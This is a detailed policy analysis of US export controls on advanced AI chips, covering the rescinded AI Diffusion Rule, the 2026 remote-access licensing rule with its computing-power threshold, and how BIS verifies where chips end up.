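The Biden administration argued that the United States should supply the world's AI while keeping adversaries from using it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the AI Diffusion Rule would thwart smuggling and close other loopholes. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule aimed to keep the most advanced AI technology away from foreign adversaries, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

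The best argument for the rule is that BIS would not have had to identify smugglers or Chinese cloud users first. A Chinese developer can rent chips through a local company, and a smuggler can buy them through one, but either way someone has to order a lot of chips. Under a worldwide license requirement, BIS would have seen those orders before the chips left. The country caps would have limited shipments to places where local demand did not explain the purchases, even if nobody could prove who the final users were.

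Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that diversion to China had to be prevented but stressed how far the rule went to do so. The rule expanded controls aimed at China and a few other countries into a system that set how many chips a buyer could have, where the buyer could put them and how it had to secure them.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia publicly opposed the rule. Nvidia and other companies argued that it would stifle American innovation, an argument that Kharon says BIS later took up. The White House replied that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license. But most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, so the rule affected a much larger share of Nvidia's chips than of its orders.

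A related worry is that countries that reach their caps would buy Chinese chips instead. This was not much of a danger in 2025 and 2026, when Chinese factories could not supply even their own market. The danger would increase if Chinese production grew, and a cap lasting until 2027 would have given buyers time to look for other suppliers.

The rule would have hurt US cloud companies mainly by limiting their freedom to decide where to build. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 H100s' worth in Malaysia, however cheap the electricity was. That is still more than the cap for all of Malaysia's unapproved buyers, and the limit would have risen as the company added computing power. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were also better placed than small operators to meet the security conditions. The rule might therefore have favored the largest US companies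 abroad, even though it restricted them.

Governments in the middle group objected to their status as well as the caps. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) notes considerable pushback from US allies. Governments could respond to the caps by signing an agreement and helping local companies win national approval, which had separate, much higher limits. But this meant negotiating export controls with Washington for access that Germany and Japan got automatically. The rule also gave India and Malta the same cap, which is hard to defend as a measure of diversion risk.

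The rule also divided the European Union, placing ten of its 27 members in the allied group and leaving out 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal. Servers can normally move between member countries without a customs check, but a Polish company's supplier would have had to treat a short trip from Germany as a controlled export. In the rule's defense, its caps limited where chips could be located, not the use of AI. A company in Warsaw could have rented chips in Frankfurt to run its models, though not to train one above the threshold.

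The objections to the caps are stronger than the objections to licensing. BIS could have required licenses for large orders everywhere and learned who was buying without setting the same limit for 120 countries. The administration combined the two, and when the caps became politically unsustainable, BIS also lost the information it would have gained from licensing.

### May 2025: the announcement and the guidance

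The rule's docket (BIS, 2025) had received 67 comments when the comment period ended in mid-May. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, without waiting for BIS to answer the comments. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule later.

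BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement, one on the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and two on renting and smuggling.

The policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025), explained when existing controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply to training models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A license might be required to ship chips to a cloud provider that would train models for such a company, to use chips the provider already has for that purpose, or, for a US person, to support the training. BIS said this updated its earlier advisory opinions, which had placed remote access outside the EAR.

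Under the statement, training a model for a Chinese company triggered the license requirement only if the exporter or provider had "knowledge" that the model would serve a weapons or military intelligence purpose. A supplier that knew only that a Malaysian data center trained shopping assistants for a Shenzhen company was probably within the rules. But BIS added that it might put foreign companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for training models that could support such purposes, even if they had broken no rule. Foreign operators that depended on Nvidia could not easily ignore that threat.

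The press release mentioned both training and running Chinese AI models, but the policy statement covered only training. Its wording therefore did not cover ByteDance's plan to use chips in Malaysia to serve customers abroad.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed eleven warning signs and seven checks for sellers. The warning signs included customers who had received no advanced chips before October 2022, who gave no installation address, or who could not confirm that their data center had enough power and cooling. Another was a cloud provider that could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China.

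Under the guidance, sellers were to look more closely at data centers that could power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because these could provide enough computing power to train AI models for companies of concern. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, 10 megawatts would power about 8,000 H100s. The Malaysian operator's 20,000 chips would need 25 megawatts, so its supplier should have asked further questions and requested a signed statement that the operator was not providing chips to train models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

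These checks relied heavily on what the buyer said. BIS recommended site visits or independent auditors as good practice but did not require them. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Super Micro case supplied false leases and replica servers, and such people would presumably also sign a false statement. The guidance was still useful as evidence, because a seller that had read its warning signs and ignored them would find it harder to deny "knowledge" later.

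### Eighteen months without a clear rule

The rule's text stayed in the EAR until November 2026 because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. It included a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. Some of the text had already taken effect. In January, BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had told companies that they could use the license exceptions and apply for approved status immediately, before the May deadline.

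The rule had also absorbed some older requirements, so it was hard to know which still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that parts of the rule had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations, and that their status was unclear after May 2025. The headquarters test remained in doubt for a full year.

Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers had reason to think they could continue. National Law Review concluded in 2025 that once BIS formally rescinded the rule, no US export control would restrict such cloud services, and companies could use lawfully acquired chips to develop AI for Chinese customers. On this reading, the US government replaced its only direct limit on offshore training with a warning about military uses. ByteDance's Malaysian deal became public during this period.

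### Selling H200s to China

While BIS had no replacement for the rule, the administration loosened its policy on direct sales to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" there (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The H200 is a version of the H100 with the same TPP but more and faster memory. On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips.

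The conditions were strict:

- **US supply.** Exporters had to certify that there were enough of the chips for customers in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States, according to JD Supra.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each batch before export. The laboratory could not be under the control of a company from Macau or a D:5 country.
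- **Buyers.** The Chinese purchaser had to have compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers, as BIS (2026) explained.
- **Remote users.** Exporters had to identify the customer's remote users in a list of countries of concern, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

The revised license review policy covered only exports from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips shipped to China from any other country. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would have to enter the United States before going on to China. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump announced a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which let the government collect money when they entered the country.

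For most of 2026, BIS therefore stood to learn more about an H200 sold lawfully to Shanghai than about one sold to Johor. The Shanghai sale needed a license, a laboratory test and information about remote users, while the Johor sale normally needed no license. However, there may have been few such Chinese sales. Before BIS posted the rule, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*), and Beijing later withheld approval for purchases.

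### The formal end

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that created the new controls on remote access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the agency had never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, the exemption for allied buyers, the yearly allowance for small buyers and the program for approved data center operators.

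BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, and a license exception that lets private companies receive controlled chips to develop, make or store them for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Server makers in middle-group countries would have struggled without the exception.

### What the rule would have caught

No company ever had to comply with the caps, so any judgment of their effect is a guess based on the rule's text, though the known cases make it less speculative. The table assumes that the Blackwell chips in the Jakarta and Shanghai cases were B200s and uses National Law Review's figure of 36,000 TPP per chip.

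| Case | Aggregate TPP | Likely treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 1.3 billion | Above Malaysia's whole cap; possible only with a doubled cap or an approved operator |
| 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, used by INF Tech | 83 million | License needed; about a tenth of Indonesia's cap, so BIS would normally approve |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | 540 million | No license if the provider was Japanese-owned and the chips were in an allied country; provider promises not to host training above the threshold |
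| 300 servers rented by the developer with the hard drives | 38 million if each held eight H100s | None, because the chips were in place before May 2025 |
| Alleged $510 million of diverted Super Micro servers | 116 to 188 million if all H100s | License needed for deliveries after May 15, 2025 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai | 2.6 million | Within the yearly allowance, and below the size that required advance notice |

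The rule would have limited the largest offshore rental projects in Southeast Asia. ByteDance's operator, Aolani, had only about $100 million of hardware before the deal and would have had to get national approval, report its customers to BIS and refuse training runs above the threshold. Smaller deals would mostly have gone ahead. In the Jakarta case, BIS would have seen Indosat's name on the license application and might never have learned of INF Tech unless it asked who would use the chips. INF Tech could have lawfully trained its models as long as each stayed below 10^26 operations.

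The training threshold was probably too high to stop most Chinese developers who rented chips abroad. A developer could have trained a capable model with 10^25 operations without coming under the control on weights, and better algorithms would have made such a model more capable each year. Developers who needed chips to run models for users faced no limit except supply.

Licensing would have done more against smuggling through large front companies. A buyer of $2.5 billion of servers for a Thai company would have had to apply for a license, and the purchase, at 36,000 to 58,000 chips, would have used most or all of Thailand's cap. Prosecutors say the $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, just before the license requirement was due to take effect. The buyers may have been rushing to beat the deadline, though the dates alone don't prove it.

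Small shipments and false papers would have remained a problem. Hsu and his company admitted to disguising what their goods were, and smugglers who mislabel AI chips don't apply for licenses under any rule. The yearly allowance was enough for ten racks like the one in Shanghai, and unrelated front companies could each have claimed a full allowance. Smugglers might also have moved more of their business to allied countries, where buyers had no cap. Taiwanese officials already suspected that one shipment had reached Hong Kong through Japan.

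## Licensing remote access: the rule of November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses based on who bought chips and where they were going. Under its replacement, the 2026 remote access rule, licensing also depends on who logs in to the chips. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. WilmerHale sees this as evidence that US agencies were split over whether to issue it.

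The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". BIS explains in a footnote that an executive order introduced the new term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and no part of the rule requires a model to be smarter than people.

Before shipping AI chips abroad, a seller now has to determine whether the data center will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or Country Group D:5, and whether the chips are going to one of five countries where BIS thinks diversion is especially likely. If either is true, the seller may need a license.

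### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A seller needs a license to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The requirement covers every foreign country, so it applies equally to data centers in Tokyo and Johor. According to National Law Review, no license exceptions apply.

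China is the main target, but Country Group D:5 has 22 members. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia among them, so a data center in Bangkok would have to count a Cambodian customer as well as a Chinese one.

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It takes fewer of Nvidia's newer chips, either 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Five racks like those that turned up in Shanghai, with 72 Blackwell chips each, would be enough.

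All the Chinese rentals with a published chip count exceed the threshold. The 300 servers that the developer with the hard drives used in Malaysia would be about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta are seven times the threshold, Tencent's in Japan 45 times, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia 108 times.

Separate sites count together toward the threshold if they are "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta and running them as one service. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating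 the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, regardless of duration, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for five years doesn't. The calculation is harder for a cloud that pools its chips. If Chinese customers use a tenth of the hours on 5,000 H100s, they might have access to 500 chips or to all 5,000. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to work out their own way to measure aggregate TPP across their customers.

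### What a cluster below the threshold could train

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic (12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion), whichever chips the data center uses.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 757 H100s, just below the threshold, and keeps them at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

FLOP = 757 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24

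Few developers publish enough detail about their training runs to compare them with this, but some that release their models' weights do. A common approximation is that training takes six FLOP per active weight per token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 37 billion active weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained its 2025 model Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model.

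| Training run | FLOP | Time on 757 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 115 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 127 days |
| Largest Llama 3 model (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| A run at the 10^26 reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

DeepSeek's own records suggest a somewhat longer time for its model. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. Supplying that many chip-hours would take 757 chips about five months.

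A Chinese developer could therefore train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. The developer would also need computing power for experiments before the final run, which DeepSeek's figure doesn't include. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest models with published weights at its release, but by late 2026 the leading models were far ahead of it. The threshold prevents a developer from training a leading model with a single rental but still allows useful models to be trained.

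Computing power counts toward the threshold whether it is used to train models or to run them. BIS says it wants to keep companies of concern from using large amounts of computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The computing power ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia to serve customers abroad therefore counts too.

### What the seller has to find out

The license requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", so a seller used to be safer if it didn't ask who a data center's customers were. BIS has added a note to section 744.24 that makes ignorance hard to use as a defense.

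Take a server maker that has an order for 4,000 H100s from an operator in Japan:

1. The server maker asks the operator for information about its know-your-customer checks. These have to cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the operator's customers.
2. It considers whether any customer from elsewhere trains or provides AI models for a Chinese company.
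3. It adds up the computing power that such customers have, or will have, at the site and any linked sites.
4. If the total is 12 million TPP or less and the answers are complete, the server maker can ship without a license. It must tell the operator that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission, and that the operator has to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance (National Law Review).
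5. If the total is higher, the server maker needs a license. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

The presumption is the biggest change for sellers. BIS's guidance of May 2025 listed eleven warning signs, one of which was a cloud provider's failure to confirm where its users were headquartered. Now, if an operator refuses to answer, the seller cannot go ahead with the sale unless it gets the information elsewhere or BIS grants a license.

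Operators may not have the answers either, because a customer can be a reseller with its own customers, and existing contracts may not entitle the operator to ask about them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says some operators may need to amend those contracts, and their customers may need to amend contracts with the companies they serve.

Most of the information still comes from the buyer, and a smuggler who can forge a lease can also forge a customer list. The seller must keep the records and be able to produce them, but BIS doesn't automatically see the list, so an official may first read it after something has gone wrong. The checks will probably work better on established operators, which have a reputation and future chip supplies to lose, than on new companies with no track record.

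According to WilmerHale, BIS can also notify a company that it needs a license for particular items going to particular people or places, even if the company hasn't reached that conclusion itself.

### When the use changes after delivery

An operator that receives chips lawfully may still need a license later, because BIS counts a change of use as an in-country transfer. If an operator in Osaka rents 700 H100s to a Shenzhen company and then agrees to add 100 more, it needs a license before adding them. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that US companies running data centers abroad are not exempt.

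Operators already over the threshold must have a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, if they want to continue. A pending application may therefore not be enough. Operators without a license by then will, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions."

BIS left parts of this deadline unclear. The deadline applies to operators that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, which BIS didn't define there, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million TPP. WilmerHale also notes that BIS didn't say which prohibition the license would lift. An operator that has received all its chips and changes nothing makes no new shipment or transfer. Its main risk may be losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips, which matters far more to a growing cloud company than to one with no plans to expand.

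BIS will consider applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the one for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. When it loosened its policy on direct sales to China in January 2026, BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. It would therefore normally refuse to let ByteDance buy B200s for its own Malaysian data center, but it would weigh the merits of an operator's application to rent ByteDance the same chips.

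### The exception for recommender systems

A data center doesn't need a license under section 744.24 for computing power it provides only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Online shops use such systems to suggest purchases, and TikTok uses one to choose the next video. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as other uses. The exception doesn't cover systems with generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

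The exception could matter most to ByteDance, which needs to rank videos for users across Southeast Asia. But it covers only chips used "exclusively" for such work. Chips that ranked videos during the day and trained a chatbot at night wouldn't qualify, nor would chips running a feed that also generates captions or pictures.

Anyone who relies on the exception must file a report with BIS, which publishes instructions on its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. BIS therefore learns of these arrangements directly and, in that respect, knows more about them than about rentals just below the threshold. It still has to trust the report, because a rack of B200s looks the same from outside whether it is ranking videos or training a language model.

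### Licenses for five countries

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license regardless of who the data center's customers are. The requirement depends on the destination, so it also covers a few H100s that a Malaysian hospital buys for its own use. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among companies that BIS has approved in advance, but BIS's summary mentions only the five countries.

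BIS will judge these applications case by case as well. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on what its government does. The rule does not cap the country's total, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

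The destination requirement doesn't apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier has to send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS gets much of the information it would have received in a license application, but only after the chips have shipped.

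This exclusion gives US cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Microsoft can add servers in Johor without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a license. A US headquarters is also weak evidence that chips will stay where they are, since Hao Global, which admitted to smuggling, was a Houston company.

US companies still have to comply with section 744.24. ChinaTalk believes Oracle runs a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor. A supplier could deliver more chips to Oracle in Malaysia without a destination-based license, but because the computing power is for ByteDance, it would need a license under section 744.24 if ByteDance's share exceeds the threshold. The exclusion may also change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has recently spoken of possible restrictions on US companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear what policy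 might follow.

The rule also tightens the controls on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. BIS presumes that certain chips from the most advanced production lines are AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show this. Factories also need a license to deliver such AI chips if BIS hasn't approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight warns that this could disrupt designers in countries that BIS didn't mean to target. Companies headquartered in Israel, for example, can't qualify as "authorized" designers, so they need individual approval from BIS.

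### Was renting most of a data center already illegal?

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS also interpreted the word "for" in the 2023 headquarters test, now in section 744.23 of the EAR. It wrote that the test had always covered chips for a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was such a company, and it defined "primary" as using more than half of the data center's total computing power. BIS added that companies that had interpreted the requirement more narrowly and broken it should report themselves.

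Section 744.24 sets a threshold for computing power, while BIS interprets section 744.23 as depending on the customer's share of the data center. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data center, it reaches only 8% of the 12 million TPP threshold, but the seller needs a license under section 744.23. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data center, it has only a tenth of the chips, but its rental is 13 times the threshold.

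BIS's reading would affect arrangements like ByteDance's deal with Aolani. The planned B200 cluster was worth many times as much as Aolani's existing hardware, so ByteDance would probably have used nearly all of Aolani's computing power. INF Tech's case is harder because it depends on what counts as the data center. INF Tech may have used all 32 racks that Indosat bought, but a smaller share of all the hardware in the building.

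National Law Review objects that BIS is applying a new prohibition retroactively, and BIS's conduct gives the objection some support. Its advisory opinions had treated renting computing power as outside the EAR, as Legal 500 notes, and its May 2025 warning to cloud providers covered only weapons and military intelligence uses. If BIS had always required a license whenever a Chinese company was the main customer, it could have given a much simpler warning.

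BIS can reasonably answer that its old opinions concerned the service of providing computing power, while section 744.23 concerns the delivery of chips. Renting could be free of controls even though shipping chips that a Chinese company had effectively ordered was not. This answer is much less convincing when an operator bought chips for the general market and a Chinese company later rented 55% of them, because the seller could not have known that 50% was the limit.

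The assurance that BIS (2026) gave genuine data center operators in its May guidance can also be read in two ways. It applied only to operators acting consistently with the EAR, so BIS can say the assurance never covered those whose main customer is a Chinese company.

Companies with such customers must now decide whether to report themselves. Doing so would mean admitting to something that many lawyers thought was legal, but staying silent could look worse if BIS's reading prevails. BIS may find it more useful to threaten companies with the claim than to prosecute them, because a defendant could argue that it had no fair warning. Defendants cannot make that argument about new deals, because the 50% test has been public since November 2026.

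### Hard cases

**Several small leases.** A Chinese developer could rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators in Japan. Its total would be about 23.7 million TPP, almost twice the threshold, but each operator would provide only about 7.9 million. Unless the sites are linked, none of the operators needs a license under section 744.24, and they might not know about each other's leases. Slow connections between the three clusters would make it hard to use them for one training run, but the developer could train three smaller models or serve users from all of them.

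If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, they have 15.8 million TPP together but only 1.6 million each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't clearly settle whether to add them up. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to "an entity" in its explanation, so its wording supports either answer. Katten's summary uses the singular. A cautious operator would add them up, because the rule is meant to limit what a data center supplies to companies of concern as a group.

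The license requirement doesn't depend on the nationality of a company's founders. Under the basic test, a company with Chinese founders can rent as much computing as it likes if it has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent in China. But sellers must also find out whether anyone located in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a data center's customers. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and Holland & Knight thinks that control may count as well as formal ownership.

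If the founders moved to Singapore and kept their shares, their company is probably outside the rule. If the largest shareholder still runs the business from Shenzhen, a seller should treat that as a warning sign. Many start-ups fall between these cases because Chinese investors hold a minority of the shares and have some influence over decisions. The rule doesn't set an ownership percentage that counts as control, so two sellers could reach different conclusions about the same company.

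A Shenzhen company can rent 10,000 H100s in a Virginia data center without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. National Law Review explains that the section applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and renting out a chip that stays in Virginia is neither. Controls on help with weapons and similar work still apply to the US operator.

This result is odd, because the same company would trigger a license requirement by renting 758 H100s in Norway. BIS has a legal reason for the difference, since its authority over remote access is uncertain even for chips that have left the country, and more so for chips that haven't. US authorities can also get information more easily from a company in Virginia than from one abroad. But the government never finalized the 2024 proposal that would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, so those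 companies have no general duty to report such a rental in the United States.

**Models trained by others.** A Chinese company could pay a developer in South Korea to rent the chips and train a model for it. The BIS rule covers this by treating a data center as providing computing power "for" a Chinese company if its customer is training a model for that company, helping to train one, or providing models to it. A seller or operator that knows of the arrangement has to count those chips.

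The part about providing models could cover a lot of ordinary business. Suppose the South Korean developer trains a model for its own purposes on 5,000 H100s and then sells access to a thousand companies, one of them a retailer in Shanghai. Read literally, the rule could require a license for the data center, though few people would say that the developer rented 5,000 chips for the retailer. Unless BIS explains how to divide the chips among the developer's customers, operators will have to guess.

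The test is what the seller or operator knows when it ships the chips or changes their use. If the South Korean developer finishes its model and only then finds a Chinese buyer for the weights, perhaps nobody knew of a restricted use at either point. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of the largest closed models could have covered that sale, but BIS has removed that control.

### Reactions and early effects

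Soon after the rule came out, The Tech Portal reported that Nvidia had told partners it would pause server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule at least partly forced the pause, because most recipients there now needed a license. Suppliers could finish only deliveries that were already on their way, and had 30 days to do so. The pause would go further than the rule requires if it also covered US cloud companies, which don't need a license based on destination.

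Lenders also became cautious and froze the $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance used. A bank that finances chips for a Chinese tenant now has to consider whether the tenant will still be allowed to use them after February 17. Some of Chinese customers' long leases may end within a few months of the rule's publication. Katten says the rule may affect companies that finance data centers, as well as owners, operators and suppliers.

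The possible losses are large. Natixis estimates that about a third of the data center capacity operating in the four countries had links to China. An operator that lost a third of its customers and couldn't replace them would fall well below the 80% rental rate that a debt-funded B200 cluster needs to cover its costs. Much of the China-linked capacity presumably contains ordinary servers that the rule doesn't cover, but operators that built mainly for Chinese AI developers have reason to worry.

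The effect on Chinese developers will depend on how many licenses BIS grants, which is hard to predict because the agency will review applications case by case. Operators can apply for a license, replace their Chinese customers, or cut their rentals to those customers to below 12 million TPP. If many choose the last option, Chinese developers may spread their work across more, smaller providers. That would make it harder for them to train large models and harder for US officials to add up their total use.

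Until January 19, companies can submit comments asking BIS to change the rule. Morrison Foerster recommends that they address the threshold and how to add up computing power across sites. After comments close, BIS will have 29 days to clarify the rule before existing operators must have their licenses.

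## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

Licenses and customer checks, including those under the 2026 remote access rule, depend heavily on what buyers and operators tell the seller. To test those answers, BIS can send someone to check that the chips are in the building, or time a chip's reply to a signal, since a fast reply can show that the chip is near the sender. It can also examine a cloud provider's records to see how much computing a customer used.

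### Visits and serial numbers

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A pre-license check tests whether a prospective buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification tests whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as declared. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates do most of this work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its officers abroad carried out about 88% of all the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number of these officers at 25, which works out to about 65 checks each that year. The total covers everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory chemicals, and BIS doesn't say how many checks involved AI chips.

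BIS has enough staff to inspect the large declared data centers abroad, but far too few to search for missing chips. It made 1,840 checks in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that chip designers have supplied 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. One check can cover thousands of chips, however, because officers visit buildings and large data centers hold that many. If a million AI chips abroad were in sites of 10,000 each, BIS could visit every site twice a year with 200 checks, or 11% of its 2025 total. Each visit would take longer than an ordinary check, and officers would need to know where the sites were.

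BIS also checks few exports and has trouble following up on the checks it plans. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment verifications against 1,786,369 exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 verifications that BIS selected there over five years, 99 were still open in its tracking system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Among the other 76, half had been open for more than a year, and in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the system doesn't alert anyone to overdue work. A separate audit by the same office found weaknesses in how BIS picks high-risk shipments to check.

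More money may help. BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026 and asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, which would pay for 40 more export control officers abroad and about 290 more agents (Mondaq, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (Mondaq, *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). Hiring more officers would not fix the tracking system, which BIS plans to replace.

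### What an inspector can establish

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. If the seller has supplied a complete list of serial numbers, the inspector can pick some at random and ask to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number picked)

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site should hold 2,000 chips or 20,000. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs to check about 230 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a buyer who has resold a large part of an order than one who has diverted a few servers.

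Avellar and Grunewald compare visits with two cheaper substitutes. BIS could run these itself or leave them to outside auditors.

| Check | How it works | Main burden | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Inspector compares serial numbers with sales records and tests whether the machines run | Travel, staff time, access to the building | Staged equipment or false papers |
| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever a remote auditor directs them | Operator's staff time | Staged or AI-generated video |
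| Return request | Owner must send a particular chip to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours | Secure storage and trained staff at the embassy | Counterfeit chips; no complete register of serial numbers |

A few return requests would cause little disruption, because operators already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS doesn't yet use return requests, and it would first have to build a register of who owns which chip.

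The alleged Super Micro scheme shows why an inspector can't rely on labels. Besides describing the replica servers, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of the operator's representatives in advance and confirm that the equipment works. A working chip can also identify itself cryptographically, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

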